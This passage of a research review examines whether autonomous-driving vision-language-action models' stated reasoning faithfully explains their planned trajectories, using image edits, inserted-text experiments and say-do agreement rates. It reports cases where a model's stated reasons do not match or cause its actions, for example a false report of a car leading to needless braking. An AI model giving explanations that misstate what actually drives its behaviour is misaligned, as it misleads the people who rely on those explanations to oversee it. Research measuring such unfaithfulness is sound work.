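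Manalu and colleagues call the connection between reasoning and action weak because even the largest effect of a rewritten decision was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a harsh standard, since losing all vision disrupts the whole plan, while a correct response to "nudge left" instead of "nudge right" might be a shift of a metre or so. Comparing each movement with the one the new decision calls for would be more informative.

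The researchers also edited the images to erase objects that the models had given as reasons. The new stated reasoning no longer mentioned those objects, which suggests that these references depend on the images. But the planned trajectory did not always match the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its planned path stayed about the same. The article does not report how often this happened.

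Finally, the researchers checked whether unedited trajectories ended on the side stated in the preceding text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases on one data set and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-R1's did in 59 of 121 cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155, both no better than chance.

Mayumu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Alpamayo-R1's stated nudges matched its trajectories 100% of the time. How sideways movement is measured may explain part of the difference. On a road that bends left, a car can nudge right within its lane and still end up to the left of where it started. Measuring sideways movement relative to the lane would show how many of the apparent contradictions are real.

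### Agreement without faithfulness

A driving model's plan can match its stated decision even when its stated reason is false. Suppose a car has started to brake and the model writes "Slow down for the pedestrian". The DriveMind results suggest that the model could be planning to slow down only because the car's recent motion shows that it is already braking. In that case, the car would have slowed down even without the pedestrian.

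*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a driving model's text can agree with its motion even when the text's meaning does not influence that motion. In a driving simulator, ORION's text and motion agreed between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance to the obstacle. The researchers then took a text that had led ORION to brake and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION was predicted to travel over three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in shuffled order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. The text therefore affected ORION's motion, but not through its meaning. Text and motion probably agree so often because both respond to the same scene.

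Alpamayo 1.5's planned motion matched its text less often, and only 13% of the time at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car blocking the lane. This was partly because the text kept calling for braking after the car had already slowed to a crawl. The text still strongly affected the planned motion, and the effect depended on what the text said. When the researchers inserted text that falsely reported a car on an empty road, the model's predicted distance over 5.9 seconds fell by 20.1 metres. Text that called for acceleration slightly increased the predicted distance.

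Alpamayo's developers trained it on real roads, so it may rely more on text when it sees unfamiliar simulated images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits. The text influences Alpamayo 1.5 more than Alpamayo-R1, which they attribute to reinforcement learning. However, they say the newer model also has a better language model and more training data, and either could have contributed.

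This influence does not establish that the stated reasons are faithful, because the inserted texts changed the decision and the reason together. A stricter test would keep the decision the same and change only the reason, for example from "slow down for the pedestrian" to "slow down for the speed bump". Commit2Drive's planner can work without any reasons. Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model's decisions with those of a simple traffic-light rule, and the same planner carried them out without retraining. Commit2Drive's low say-do gap shows that the planner follows the language model's decisions, but it does not show why the model made them.

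Stronger influence is also dangerous when the text is wrong. According to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 still makes mistakes in its reasoning despite training for consistency. The article proposes adjusting how much the text counts. At each step, the action expert calculates how to refine the trajectory both with the text (v₁) and without it (v₀), and then uses

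v = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀).

A weight w of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a smaller weight reduces the influence of the text. If the model reports an obstacle that isn't there, a low weight could prevent unnecessary braking, but the text would then explain less of what the car does.
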